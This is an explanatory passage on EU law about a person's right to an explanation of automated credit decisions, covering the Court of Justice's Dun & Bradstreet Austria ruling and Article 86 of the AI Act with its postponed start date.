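The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as a poor risk. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to the data protection authority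 or a court, which would decide how much she could see.

The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. But she must be able to understand which of her data the system used and how, so a lender that mentioned only debt and concealed its use of postcodes would probably not meet this requirement.

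Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. The lender will have some room to decide which elements were the main ones, as with the "main parameters" of an advert.

Under the Act, this right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, so refused applicants probably can't rely on it before then.
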